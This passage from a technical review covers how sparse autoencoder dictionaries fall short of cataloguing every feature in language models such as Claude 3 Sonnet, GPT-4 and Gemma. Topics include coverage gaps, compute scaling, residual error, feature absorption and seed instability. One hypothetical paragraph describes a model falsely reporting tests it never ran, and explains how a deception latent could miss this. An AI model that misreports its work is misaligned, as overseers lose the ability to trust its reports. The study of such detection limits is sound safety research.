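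Larger dictionaries covered more concepts but still left large gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many. Yet the researchers found latents in the 34-million-latent dictionary for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs.

The test might wrongly count a borough as missing because its latent was the sixth strongest or had a poor description, or because the model represents the borough mainly at another layer. It might also count a borough as found when the description names it but is wrong about much of what the latent does. Neither problem seems likely to account for a gap of 40%. A more serious limitation for enumerative safety is that the test needs a list of known concepts, such as the boroughs. It can't show how many unfamiliar features are missing, and a complete inventory was supposed to reveal those.

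### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues then asked why some concepts had latents and others didn't. From each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), they chose 100 to 200 concepts with a single, fairly unambiguous name. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. The count was crude, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal, but elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, and those that appeared rarely did not.

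In all three dictionaries, a concept became more than 50% likely to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents, the last column of the table above. If we multiply each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the results for the three dictionaries fall on roughly the same S-shaped curve. The 50% threshold therefore depends on the number of live latents, and for the 34-million-latent dictionary it was about one mention in 12 million tokens, not one in 34 million.

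The researchers speculated that this may have to do with Zipf's law, the observation that the nth most common item in many collections is about 1/n as common as the first. If a dictionary learns concepts roughly in order of frequency, then the rarest concept in a dictionary twice as large would be about half as common.

A concept at this threshold has only even odds of an entry, so a catalogue meant to contain every concept of some kind needs those concepts to be much more common than the threshold. The rule also comes from names of familiar things in one model. Nobody knows if it holds for abstract features such as the intention to conceal something, whose frequency is hard to count. And because the autoencoder's training text was very similar to Sonnet's, the experiment can't show whether rare concepts lack latents because the autoencoder seldom saw them or because Sonnet seldom saw them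 and represents them weakly.

A missing latent also doesn't mean that the information is lost. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary with latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could specify New York City without an entry for it. This helps reconstruction, but somebody who searches the catalogue for New York City won't find it, and switching off either latent would affect many other places. A search could miss a dangerous concept in the same way, if it's represented by a combination of latents that each look harmless.

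### The cost of reaching one in a billion

By the frequency rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If only 35% of latents are alive, as in the largest Sonnet dictionary, the total has to be

10⁹ ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁹

Each latent has one direction in the encoder and one in the decoder. Anthropic has not published the width of Sonnet's activations, so suppose that it is 10,000. Each latent then needs about 20,000 parameters, and the dictionary needs

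2.9 × 10⁹ × 20,000 ≈ 5.7 × 10¹³

A dictionary with a billion live latents would need 57 trillion parameters for a single layer, or over 100 terabytes at two bytes each. If better training cut the share of dead latents to 7%, the dictionary would still need about 21 trillion parameters.

The dictionary would need more training data too. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a feature has to appear some fixed number of times in the data for an autoencoder to learn it, training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so on that assumption, doubling the dictionary's size quadruples the compute.

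Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, but thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short". They thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. That is a guess, and there is some reason to doubt it, because a model with a fixed number of parameters can represent only so many features. The compute needed therefore has an upper limit, though nobody knows what it is. Still, they drew the pessimistic conclusion that the field needs much more efficient algorithms. They suggested autoencoders built as mixtures of experts, which would use only part of the dictionary on each token, and methods that learn rare features from less data.

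### What scaling laws can predict

Because large training runs are expensive, researchers use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to many small runs and extended to predict a large one. Templeton and colleagues measured how the training loss (reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty) fell as they spent more compute. The loss followed a power law, so each doubling of compute cut it by about the same fraction. With a larger compute budget, it was best to increase both the number of latents and the number of training steps, but to increase the latents somewhat faster. They used these results to choose how long to train the 34-million-latent dictionary.

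This tells researchers how to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, but they want to know how to get good latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, explain that loss is a fair way to compare language models of different sizes because people train them for their predictions. But people train autoencoders for their latents. A bigger dictionary has an easier job because it has more directions to choose from, so its lower loss may not mean that its latents are better.

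Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore also trained autoencoders until the loss stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. With the second exponent, doubling the dictionary takes about 1.6 times as much data. This is slower than the proportional growth that Templeton and colleagues assumed, but it can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would get less and less training signal.

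The largest autoencoder in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million latents. It used the TopK design and was trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4's residual stream, taken about five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its latents were dead, meaning they had stopped firing, compared with up to 90% in some tests without countermeasures. To prevent dead latents, the researchers initialized each latent's encoder direction to match its decoder direction and added a second loss that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error.

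A dictionary of a billion latents would be about 60 times larger than this one. It would need 14 times as much data if the n^0.65 trend continued, or 60 times as much if data has to grow in proportion. Since compute scales with both latents and data, training would take between about 860 and 3,600 times the compute, still for one layer of one model. Gao and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of active latents, larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and that their error falls more slowly as the autoencoder grows.

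Gao and colleagues also measured how much worse GPT-4 predicts text when it runs on the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on the usual measure of recovered loss. But the baseline for that measure sets the residual stream to zero, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does on the reconstruction, which was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Running on the reconstruction therefore undid as much progress in next-token prediction as the last 90% of the pretraining compute had produced, though this doesn't mean that GPT-4 became 10% worse or kept 10% of its abilities. For anyone who wants to say what the model will never do, the compute estimate gives more reason for caution than the 98.2% score.

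### More layers instead of more latents

Since then, large public collections have mostly spread their latents over more of the model. The dictionaries from 2025 and 2026 in the table below are all smaller than the biggest ones from 2024, but together they cover far more places in the model.

| Work | Language models | Places covered | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | one middle layer | 1 million to 34 million |
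| Gao and colleagues, 2024, largest run | GPT-4 | one late layer | 16 million |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | every layer, three sites in each | 16,000 or 256,000, and up to 1 million at four layers |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | every layer, residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 |

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's collection, which has dictionaries for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. The million-latent versions exist only for the residual stream, at four layers between 25% and 85% of the way through each model. The collection also has transcoders for every layer and crosscoders that read the same four layers together.

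The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the input of one layer's MLP and helps predict the outputs of that layer and later ones. These address features that a model spreads over several layers, but in a simple implementation the computation grows with the square of the number of layers, because latents at each layer write to all the later ones. McDougall and colleagues reduced this to roughly linear growth by computing only with the active latents, though the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers.

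*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Deng and colleagues on the Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models with TopK dictionaries that use 50 or 100 latents per token. Its dictionaries for the 27-billion-parameter model have about 80,000 latents at each of 64 layers. Training with the same kind of second loss that Gao and colleagues used left nearly all the dictionaries with a negligible number of dead latents, so dead latents no longer seem to be the main obstacle at this scale. To keep training stable, the Qwen team dropped activations of extreme length, which occur most often on the first token of a text. This is a reasonable choice, but it means the catalogue is built without those activations.

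If Templeton's frequency rule carries over to these models, which nobody has shown, a dictionary with 80,000 live latents would have a 50% chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 80,000 tokens. With a million latents, it would have the same chance of including a concept that occurs about once in a million tokens. Having 64 such dictionaries doesn't make up for the rarer concepts each is likely to miss, since neighbouring layers carry many of the same features.

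The larger dictionaries may also have had too little training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists the training data for the first Gemma Scope. Dictionaries with 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. The largest dictionaries therefore had 64 times as many latents as the smallest but only four times the data. Under the trend for GPT-2 small, they would have needed about 12 times the data. Either the smallest dictionaries had more data than they needed or the largest had too little.

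On *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one of the chat models' collections, Google recommends dictionaries of 64,000 or 256,000 latents for general use rather than the largest ones. Google DeepMind also says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders. These collections are a shared resource for studying particular behaviours in open models, so it would be unfair to judge them as a serious attempt to list every feature.

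### The error that size does not remove

Some of the error seems to remain as dictionaries grow, so a larger budget may not fully solve the problem of small dictionaries. A large enough budget would solve it if the only problem were missing features that each eventually get a latent.

Gao and colleagues saw this in their scaling laws. A plain power law would bring the error as close to zero as one likes, but their data fitted much better with a constant added. For GPT-4, the normalised squared error with n latents, k of them active, was approximately

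exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't contain n, so no increase in the dictionary's size reduces it. With 128 active latents the formula gives these values:

| Latents | Part that shrinks with size | Constant part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

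At 16 million latents, the constant part makes up about three-quarters of the error. The billion-latent dictionary from the cost estimate would lower the total error only from 0.23 to 0.20. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong, and the constant comes from a fitted curve rather than direct observation. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain other structure besides sparse features, or just noise.

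In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error to find out what it consists of. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and collected about 247,000 activations. For each activation x, they computed the error vector, x − x̂. They then fitted a single matrix to predict this vector from x, using 150,000 of the activations, and tested it on the rest.

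The matrix explained about half of the variation in the error vector, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, and a linear formula explained between 70% and 95% of its variation.

Missing features would produce this kind of pattern. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its strength, and the dot product of the activation with the direction approximates that strength. A matrix applied to the activation can therefore predict the error from many missing features at once. It can't reproduce errors that come from the autoencoder's nonlinear steps, such as when a latent stays inactive just below its threshold or activates when it shouldn't. Engels and colleagues also checked that the matrix was not simply undoing shrinkage.

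With the number of active latents held constant, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. The unpredictable part, called nonlinear error, stayed about the same in the middle layers studied. It fell somewhat in some other layers, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure. If the middle-layer trend continues, larger dictionaries would keep picking up missing features but never eliminate the nonlinear error.

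Engels and colleagues tested whether linear and nonlinear error differ by training a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. They conclude that nonlinear error probably contains fewer features that don't yet have a latent. The differences support this but are small, and the experiment doesn't show that nonlinear error contains no features.

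The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added each part back to the reconstruction, predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. They also replaced the encoder with a slower search that chose the best combination of latents for each activation, keeping the dictionary's directions fixed. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error.

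Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones, which makes it harder to check a dictionary by training a bigger one. If the errors were scattered at random, agreement between two dictionaries would be some evidence that neither had missed much. Because the errors overlap, agreement is weaker evidence.

Another worry is that dictionaries miss what matters most. Engels and colleagues cite work by Wes Gurnee in which replacing a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions hurt its predictions more than random changes of the same size did. But two follow-up studies found that the difference disappears if the random change points from one real activation toward another. On average, then, the reconstruction error is probably not unusually harmful compared with other realistic changes, though this is little evidence about whether the error contains a particular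 safety-relevant direction.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a direction of this sort, although a harmless one. They studied translation in Gemma 3 4B by copying the activation on the last token of a successful prompt into a prompt on which the model did badly. When the successful prompt asked for English, copying at layer 16 made the model switch to English, whichever sentence the activation came from. Adding one fixed direction, the difference between the average activations of the two kinds of prompt, had the same effect. At layer 16 it raised the match with the English reference translation by 29 points on a standard scale, compared with 7 points at layer 15.

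Qian and Scherrer then looked for this direction in the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, but no set of latents reproduced its effect. The catalogue therefore has no usable entry for a direction with a large, simple influence on the model's behaviour. One possible reason is that a default applies to nearly all text, whereas the sparsity penalty favours latents that fire rarely. Qian and Scherrer also found the opposite in later layers, where the latents clearly distinguished closely related target languages, but changing the activation on the last token didn't change the output language.

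Tracing circuits through latents alone would miss the English default, because that analysis leaves out the reconstruction error. Researchers can preserve the model's behaviour by including the error in their calculations as an unlabelled term. But to claim that no deception feature feeds into some computation, they would then have to rule one out in the unlabelled term as well.

Changing the training objective may help with some of this. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries with a loss that also compares the model's predictions before and after the swap. If two errors have the same length, this loss gives a larger penalty to the one that changes the predictions more. Training should then assign the dictionary's limited latents to what the model uses. But the loss is still averaged over ordinary text, so it gives little weight to a feature that affects predictions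 only in rare circumstances.

### Testing against features that are already known

Coverage tests and reconstruction error are both indirect measures. A more direct method is to choose a setting where researchers know, or think they know, which features the model represents, and count how many of them the dictionary finds.

Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on properties they expected a good dictionary to capture, such as a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they fitted a classifier to each latent's value alone and kept the best result. On GPT-2 small, scores generally improved with more total latents but peaked at an intermediate number of active latents. The test takes little compute, but the researchers acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. It is also lenient, because the classifier uses the latent's value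 before the TopK step, so a latent can score well on a property even if it doesn't fire when the property is present.

Board games allow a more complete list of candidate features. A model that learns to predict legal moves from game records has to keep track of the board, and researchers can work out from the moves what is on each square. Each combination of piece and square is a candidate feature whose value is known at every point in the game. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and others that used board games to estimate what proportion of the true features sparse autoencoders learn. Because the list covers the whole board, a missing square lowers the dictionary's score even if nobody would have thought to look for it.

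The weakness of testing dictionaries on chess models is the assumption that a model has a separate feature for everything it must track. A chess model might represent a common arrangement of several pieces as one feature, and a dictionary that correctly captured that feature would score lower. Chess also has a small, fixed set of squares that come up in every game, whereas the difficulty with language models is the long tail of rare concepts. A good result on chess is therefore a minimum requirement, and only weak evidence of good coverage in GPT-4.

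Supervised dictionaries apply the same idea to language. Researchers pick a narrow task whose circuit they have already worked out, such as deciding which of two people in a sentence receives something. They know which facts the model needs, like each person's name and who comes first, and can use labelled examples to compute a direction for each fact. These directions form a reference dictionary for the task. In 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used features from a previously discovered circuit to evaluate sparse autoencoders. If the supervised directions can control the model's answer but the autoencoder's latents can't, the fault is probably in the autoencoder, because a good set of directions evidently exists.

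The English default in Gemma is almost an accidental test of this type, and the latents failed it. But each such comparison covers only one task, and requires someone to know beforehand what to look for.

### Training on specialist text

Training the autoencoder on different text may capture rare concepts with less compute than enlarging the dictionary. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of web text but once in a million tokens of virology papers. If the frequency rule depends on the autoencoder's own training text, a dictionary trained on the papers would need only about a million live latents to have even odds of including the concept. This would not help if the language model itself has barely learned the concept.

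Researchers can do this by mixing specialist text into the general training data, training a small dictionary on the specialist text alone, or continuing to train a finished general dictionary on the new text. They can also leave the general dictionary unchanged and train a second, small one on the errors it makes on the specialist text. Adding the two dictionaries' outputs gives the full reconstruction, in which the general latents represent grammar and common words and the new ones represent what the general dictionary missed.

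A small trial on Gemma 2B, with school and college textbooks as the specialist text, compared the last three options. Continued training and a separate small dictionary both recovered slightly more of the model's performance than training on the errors did. But continued training improved the reconstruction by slightly adjusting the existing latents, which hardly changed what they fired on, so it added almost nothing to the catalogue. The latents trained on the errors fired less often on ordinary web text, and in a blind comparison people judged them more specific to the subject than the separate dictionary's latents. New entries matter more to a catalogue than a slightly better reconstruction, so training on the errors looks like the best choice, though the evidence comes from one small model and a few subjects.

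McDougall and colleagues built dictionaries for their chat models by taking ones trained on ordinary text and fine-tuning them on conversations, which combined user prompts from public collections with answers generated by the Gemma models themselves. This fills a gap in the earlier Sonnet work, whose training text contained no chat-formatted data. It also makes it easy to compare a latent before and after fine-tuning. But if the textbook result applies here, the dictionaries could still lack separate entries for features that exist only in the chat model, because fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing latents.

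Training a dictionary on specialist text suits dangers that people can name and collect documents about, such as pathogens or software exploits. Deception is harder to cover this way, because examples of the model misleading its own user are scarce. Choosing the subject in advance also makes finding "unknown unknowns" much less likely, since a dictionary trained on virology papers will mostly find features related to virology.

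## Checking whether the entries are the right units

The finding that a dictionary covers about 60% of London's boroughs depends on treating each borough as one item. That is easy for boroughs, but nobody knows what counts as one item inside a model. If a latent can stand for half a feature, or for two features, we can't count features by counting latents. A list might then be complete only under one arbitrary way of dividing up what the model represents.

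### One city, eleven latents

In the smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent covered San Francisco. The dictionary with 4 million latents had two in its place, and the one with 34 million had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had already seen it in their one-layer model, where a single latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) became three in a larger dictionary.

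Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to recognise. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Anyone interested in the letter can use both. But splitting makes it hard to count the features. The eleven San Francisco latents might be eleven features that the smaller dictionary combined, or one feature that the larger dictionary split.

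A larger dictionary can have more latents than the model has features, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Suppose a model represents six features: three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each feature, and a blue square then activates two latents. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so that a blue square activates only one. Because training rewards sparsity, it favours the nine combinations. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the model would have 200 features, and the dictionary could have 10,000 latents.

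### Feature absorption

Splitting becomes a bigger problem when a general latent remains in the dictionary but stops firing in some of the cases it seems to cover. Chanin and colleagues found an example in a public dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent seems to fire on tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.81 out of 1. Precision is the share of the tokens it fires on that start with S, and recall is the share of tokens starting with S that it fires on. But the latent doesn't fire on "short", although the model spells that word correctly. A latent for the word "short" fires instead.

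The "short" latent carried the information about the first letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length 1) of only 0.12 with that of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it adds roughly the same amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

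Training favors this arrangement. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions u and v, each of length 1. On the token "short", both features have strength 1, so the activation is u + v. On another S-word, such as "sand", only u is present of the two. With the L1 penalty, the two possible dictionaries compare as follows.

| | Separate latents | With a merged latent |
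|---|---|---|
| Directions | u and v | u and (u + v)/√2 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | u + v | √2 × (u + v)/√2 = u + v |
| Penalty on "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Penalty on "sand" | λ | λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but the penalty is 0.59λ lower for the one with the merged latent each time "short" appears. The general latent can be inactive on "short" and still active on "sand" if its encoder direction is u − v, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 on "short" and 1 on "sand". Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for a version that doesn't scale the merged direction back to length 1, in which the penalty falls from 2λ to λ. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty on activation strength, but merging still frees one of its k places for another latent, and the researchers found absorption there too.

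The saving depends on the two features occurring together. In a toy model, the autoencoder recovered all four features perfectly when they were independent. When one feature could occur only alongside another, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing when both occurred. If the general feature's strength varied slightly, its latent often still fired in those cases, but weakly, at 0.22 instead of 1 in one example. An alarm triggered only by strong firing would miss such cases.

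Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. This fits the calculation, because a merger needs a narrow latent and larger dictionaries have more of those. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if the general latents do not activate at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. Changing the size or sparsity of an ordinary dictionary does not eliminate absorption, but Matryoshka training reduces it.

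Suppose a catalogue used for a safety search has a latent labelled "deception" that fires on con artists, poker bluffs and phishing emails. The model may also have a narrower feature for false reports about finished work. This feature always occurs together with deception, so training favours merging them for the same reason. The deception latent could then fail to fire when the model claims to have run tests it never ran. Checking the label by reading the texts on which the latent fires wouldn't reveal this, because the missing cases aren't among them. Switching off the deception latent wouldn't remove the concept in those cases either. The information is still in the dictionary under another entry, but researchers would have to recognise the narrower latent or already have labelled examples of this kind of lie to find it.

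### Taking dictionaries apart

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). People once hoped that neurons would be canonical, and later that the latents of a large enough dictionary would be. The researchers tested the second hope by comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same activations. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

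"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method it calls stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent represents something the smaller dictionary missed. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. For GPT-2, latents tended to improve the reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the latents in a dictionary of 1,536 were new compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

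Most of the remaining latents were refined versions of latents in the smaller dictionary, and the researchers could make that dictionary sparser and more accurate by swapping in the refined versions. But some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

Researchers tested whether latents are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents instead of on activations. The first dictionary had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, picked the right latent from five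 options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary similar in size to the meta-SAE.

Stitching shows clearly that small dictionaries are incomplete, which agrees with the coverage tests on Sonnet. The evidence that latents aren't atomic is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so its decomposition missed nearly half of what distinguishes them. And even if the Einstein direction overlaps with the one for scientists, later layers might still use it as a single unit. Testing this would require changing the direction and its parts separately and measuring the effect on the model's behavior. Leask and colleagues point out that they studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Sonnet's. They advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the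 task.

### Changing only the random start

A canonical set of units should also reappear when someone repeats the training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting values.

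The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing between two dictionaries. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

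Adding more runs only slowly reduces the share of latents found in just one run. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia activations and found that, on average, about 35% of one dictionary's latents had no partner in any of the other eight. As runs were added, this share fitted a curve that levels off above zero, though nine runs are too few to be sure of this. Many of the unshared latents have good descriptions, so they can't all be noise. One of them fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 when tested on new text. A catalogue from a single run would therefore leave out many interpretable entries that another run would include.

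Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty learned more of the same features across random seeds than TopK ones did, even at the same sparsity, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had reported over 90% agreement. Longer training also increased the overlap. Larger dictionaries reduced it, so enlarging a dictionary to make the catalogue more complete also makes a larger share of its entries depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than an exhaustive list of the features a model uses. They also learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope collection had the same random seed, which makes agreement between those dictionaries less informative.

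Later work suggests that the unstable latents matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. To make up for this difference in frequency, the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Deleting the unstable latents still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting the stable ones.

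The individual unstable latents differed between runs, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different runs often recover the same region but represent it with different axes. This is more reassuring for reconstruction than for a catalogue, because people have to label and inspect individual latents. A rare deception feature could also matter a great deal even if its average effect is small.

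The threshold of 0.7 in both studies is quite lenient. In the absorption example, the merged decoder direction (u + v)/√2 has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71, with v. So a pure "short" latent and one that has absorbed "starts with S" would count as the same, although a safety search requires telling them apart.

### Too few active latents

Some of these failures may come from a poor choice of L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, although researchers usually treat it as a free trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. If the model uses eleven features on an average token and the dictionary can use only five, the dictionary has to omit some features or combine them.

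One test used artificial activations with 50 known features, of which eleven were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of eleven learned all 50 correctly. With an L0 of five, every latent mixed in parts of other features, with positive amounts of those that tended to occur with its own feature and negative amounts of those that tended not to. In a language model, this might give a latent for French poetry a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter. With an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

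More training would not fix the mixing, because the mixed dictionary scores better on the training objective. At an L0 of five, its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made from the 50 true directions. A benchmark that compares reconstruction at equal L0 would therefore rank the mixed dictionary above the true one. In a smaller example with five features, the researchers started training from the correct answer with L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and training moved away from that answer.

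Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it. Latents that mix the same features have overlapping directions, so the average overlap between pairs of latents should be lowest near the correct L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also detected known concepts best near this value. Many public dictionaries use an L0 below 100, and Qwen-Scope uses 50 or 100. The right value probably varies with the model and layer, and the researchers say their measure is better at ruling out bad choices than at finding the best one. A higher L0 also gives people more latents to read per token.

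In these toy experiments, the features were perpendicular and fitted into the available dimensions, so there was no superposition to undo. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran a harder test, with 256 known features in 64 dimensions and an average of up to eight active at once. In some versions, many features could occur only with a parent feature. The theory of absorption predicts that such pairs will merge. So each of the 200 training runs could end with every true feature recovered, with merged pairs, or with neither.

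None of the 200 runs recovered the full set of features, and none merged a pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the latents did not correspond closely to the true features. In the best setting with 256 latents, a typical true feature had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the closest latent, below the 0.95 that counted as recovery. About 115 latents were active on each input, compared with about six true features. Neither longer training nor a more common optimiser helped. Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents helped most, but those latents still matched fewer than 4% of the features.

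These results show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input almost perfectly without finding the units that produced it. But they are weaker evidence about the dictionaries researchers now use. Plascencia followed a fixed protocol with the original ReLU design and an L1 penalty, fully completed only ten of its 165 planned settings, and packed many active features into few dimensions. Researchers would also have seen from the very high number of active latents that something was wrong, though the count includes latents with almost no activity. A TopK dictionary limited to six or eight active latents couldn't have failed in this way.

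### Features that are not single directions

Even a well-trained dictionary has no correct number of entries for a feature that takes up more than one dimension. The days of the week may be an example, since they seem to lie on a circle. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and others in which a cluster of GPT-2 latents reconstructed the weekday names in a cycle. More generally, a model might represent a quantity such as hue or time of day as a manifold (a curve or surface on which nearby points have similar meanings).

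A model might use one circle of radius 1 to represent the time of day. If a dictionary's latents are spaced evenly around the circle and only one is active at a time, the error is largest halfway between two neighbours. With n latents, the squared error there is sin²(180°/n), which is 15% of the squared length for eight latents, 4% for 16 and 1% for 32. Each doubling cuts the error to roughly a quarter, so adding latents keeps lowering the training loss. As the dictionary grew, its latents would tile the circle in smaller pieces, and the catalogue would have entries for "early morning" and then for "around 6:30". Each entry would be easy to label, although the model has only one feature.

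If two latents can be active at once, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild every point exactly. The number of entries for this one feature therefore depends on the sparsity setting and the size of the dictionary. Turning all the latents by the same angle doesn't make the reconstruction worse overall, so different seeds can also give different entries for the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a similar argument from 2026 work by Bhalla and others, and their own finding of unstable latents in a stable region is what that argument would predict.

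Tiling also makes the growth of dictionaries hard to interpret. A larger dictionary can reconstruct activations better and contain thousands of new, readable latents even if none of them represents a new feature.

### The case for atomic features

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, gave the fullest reply to these doubts. They start from a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the vector for a text x is

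f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each aᵢ is a fixed direction. The strengths zᵢ(x) are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any text. The theory also assumes that two different sparse combinations never produce the same vector. This excludes cases like the pentagon, where features 1 and 3 together can produce the same vector as feature 2 alone.

The researchers prove that this set of directions is unique in a strong sense if every combination of K features can occur. No other dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer active entries, and a dictionary with fewer entries in total would need at least twice as many active ones for some text. They call the features in this set atomic.

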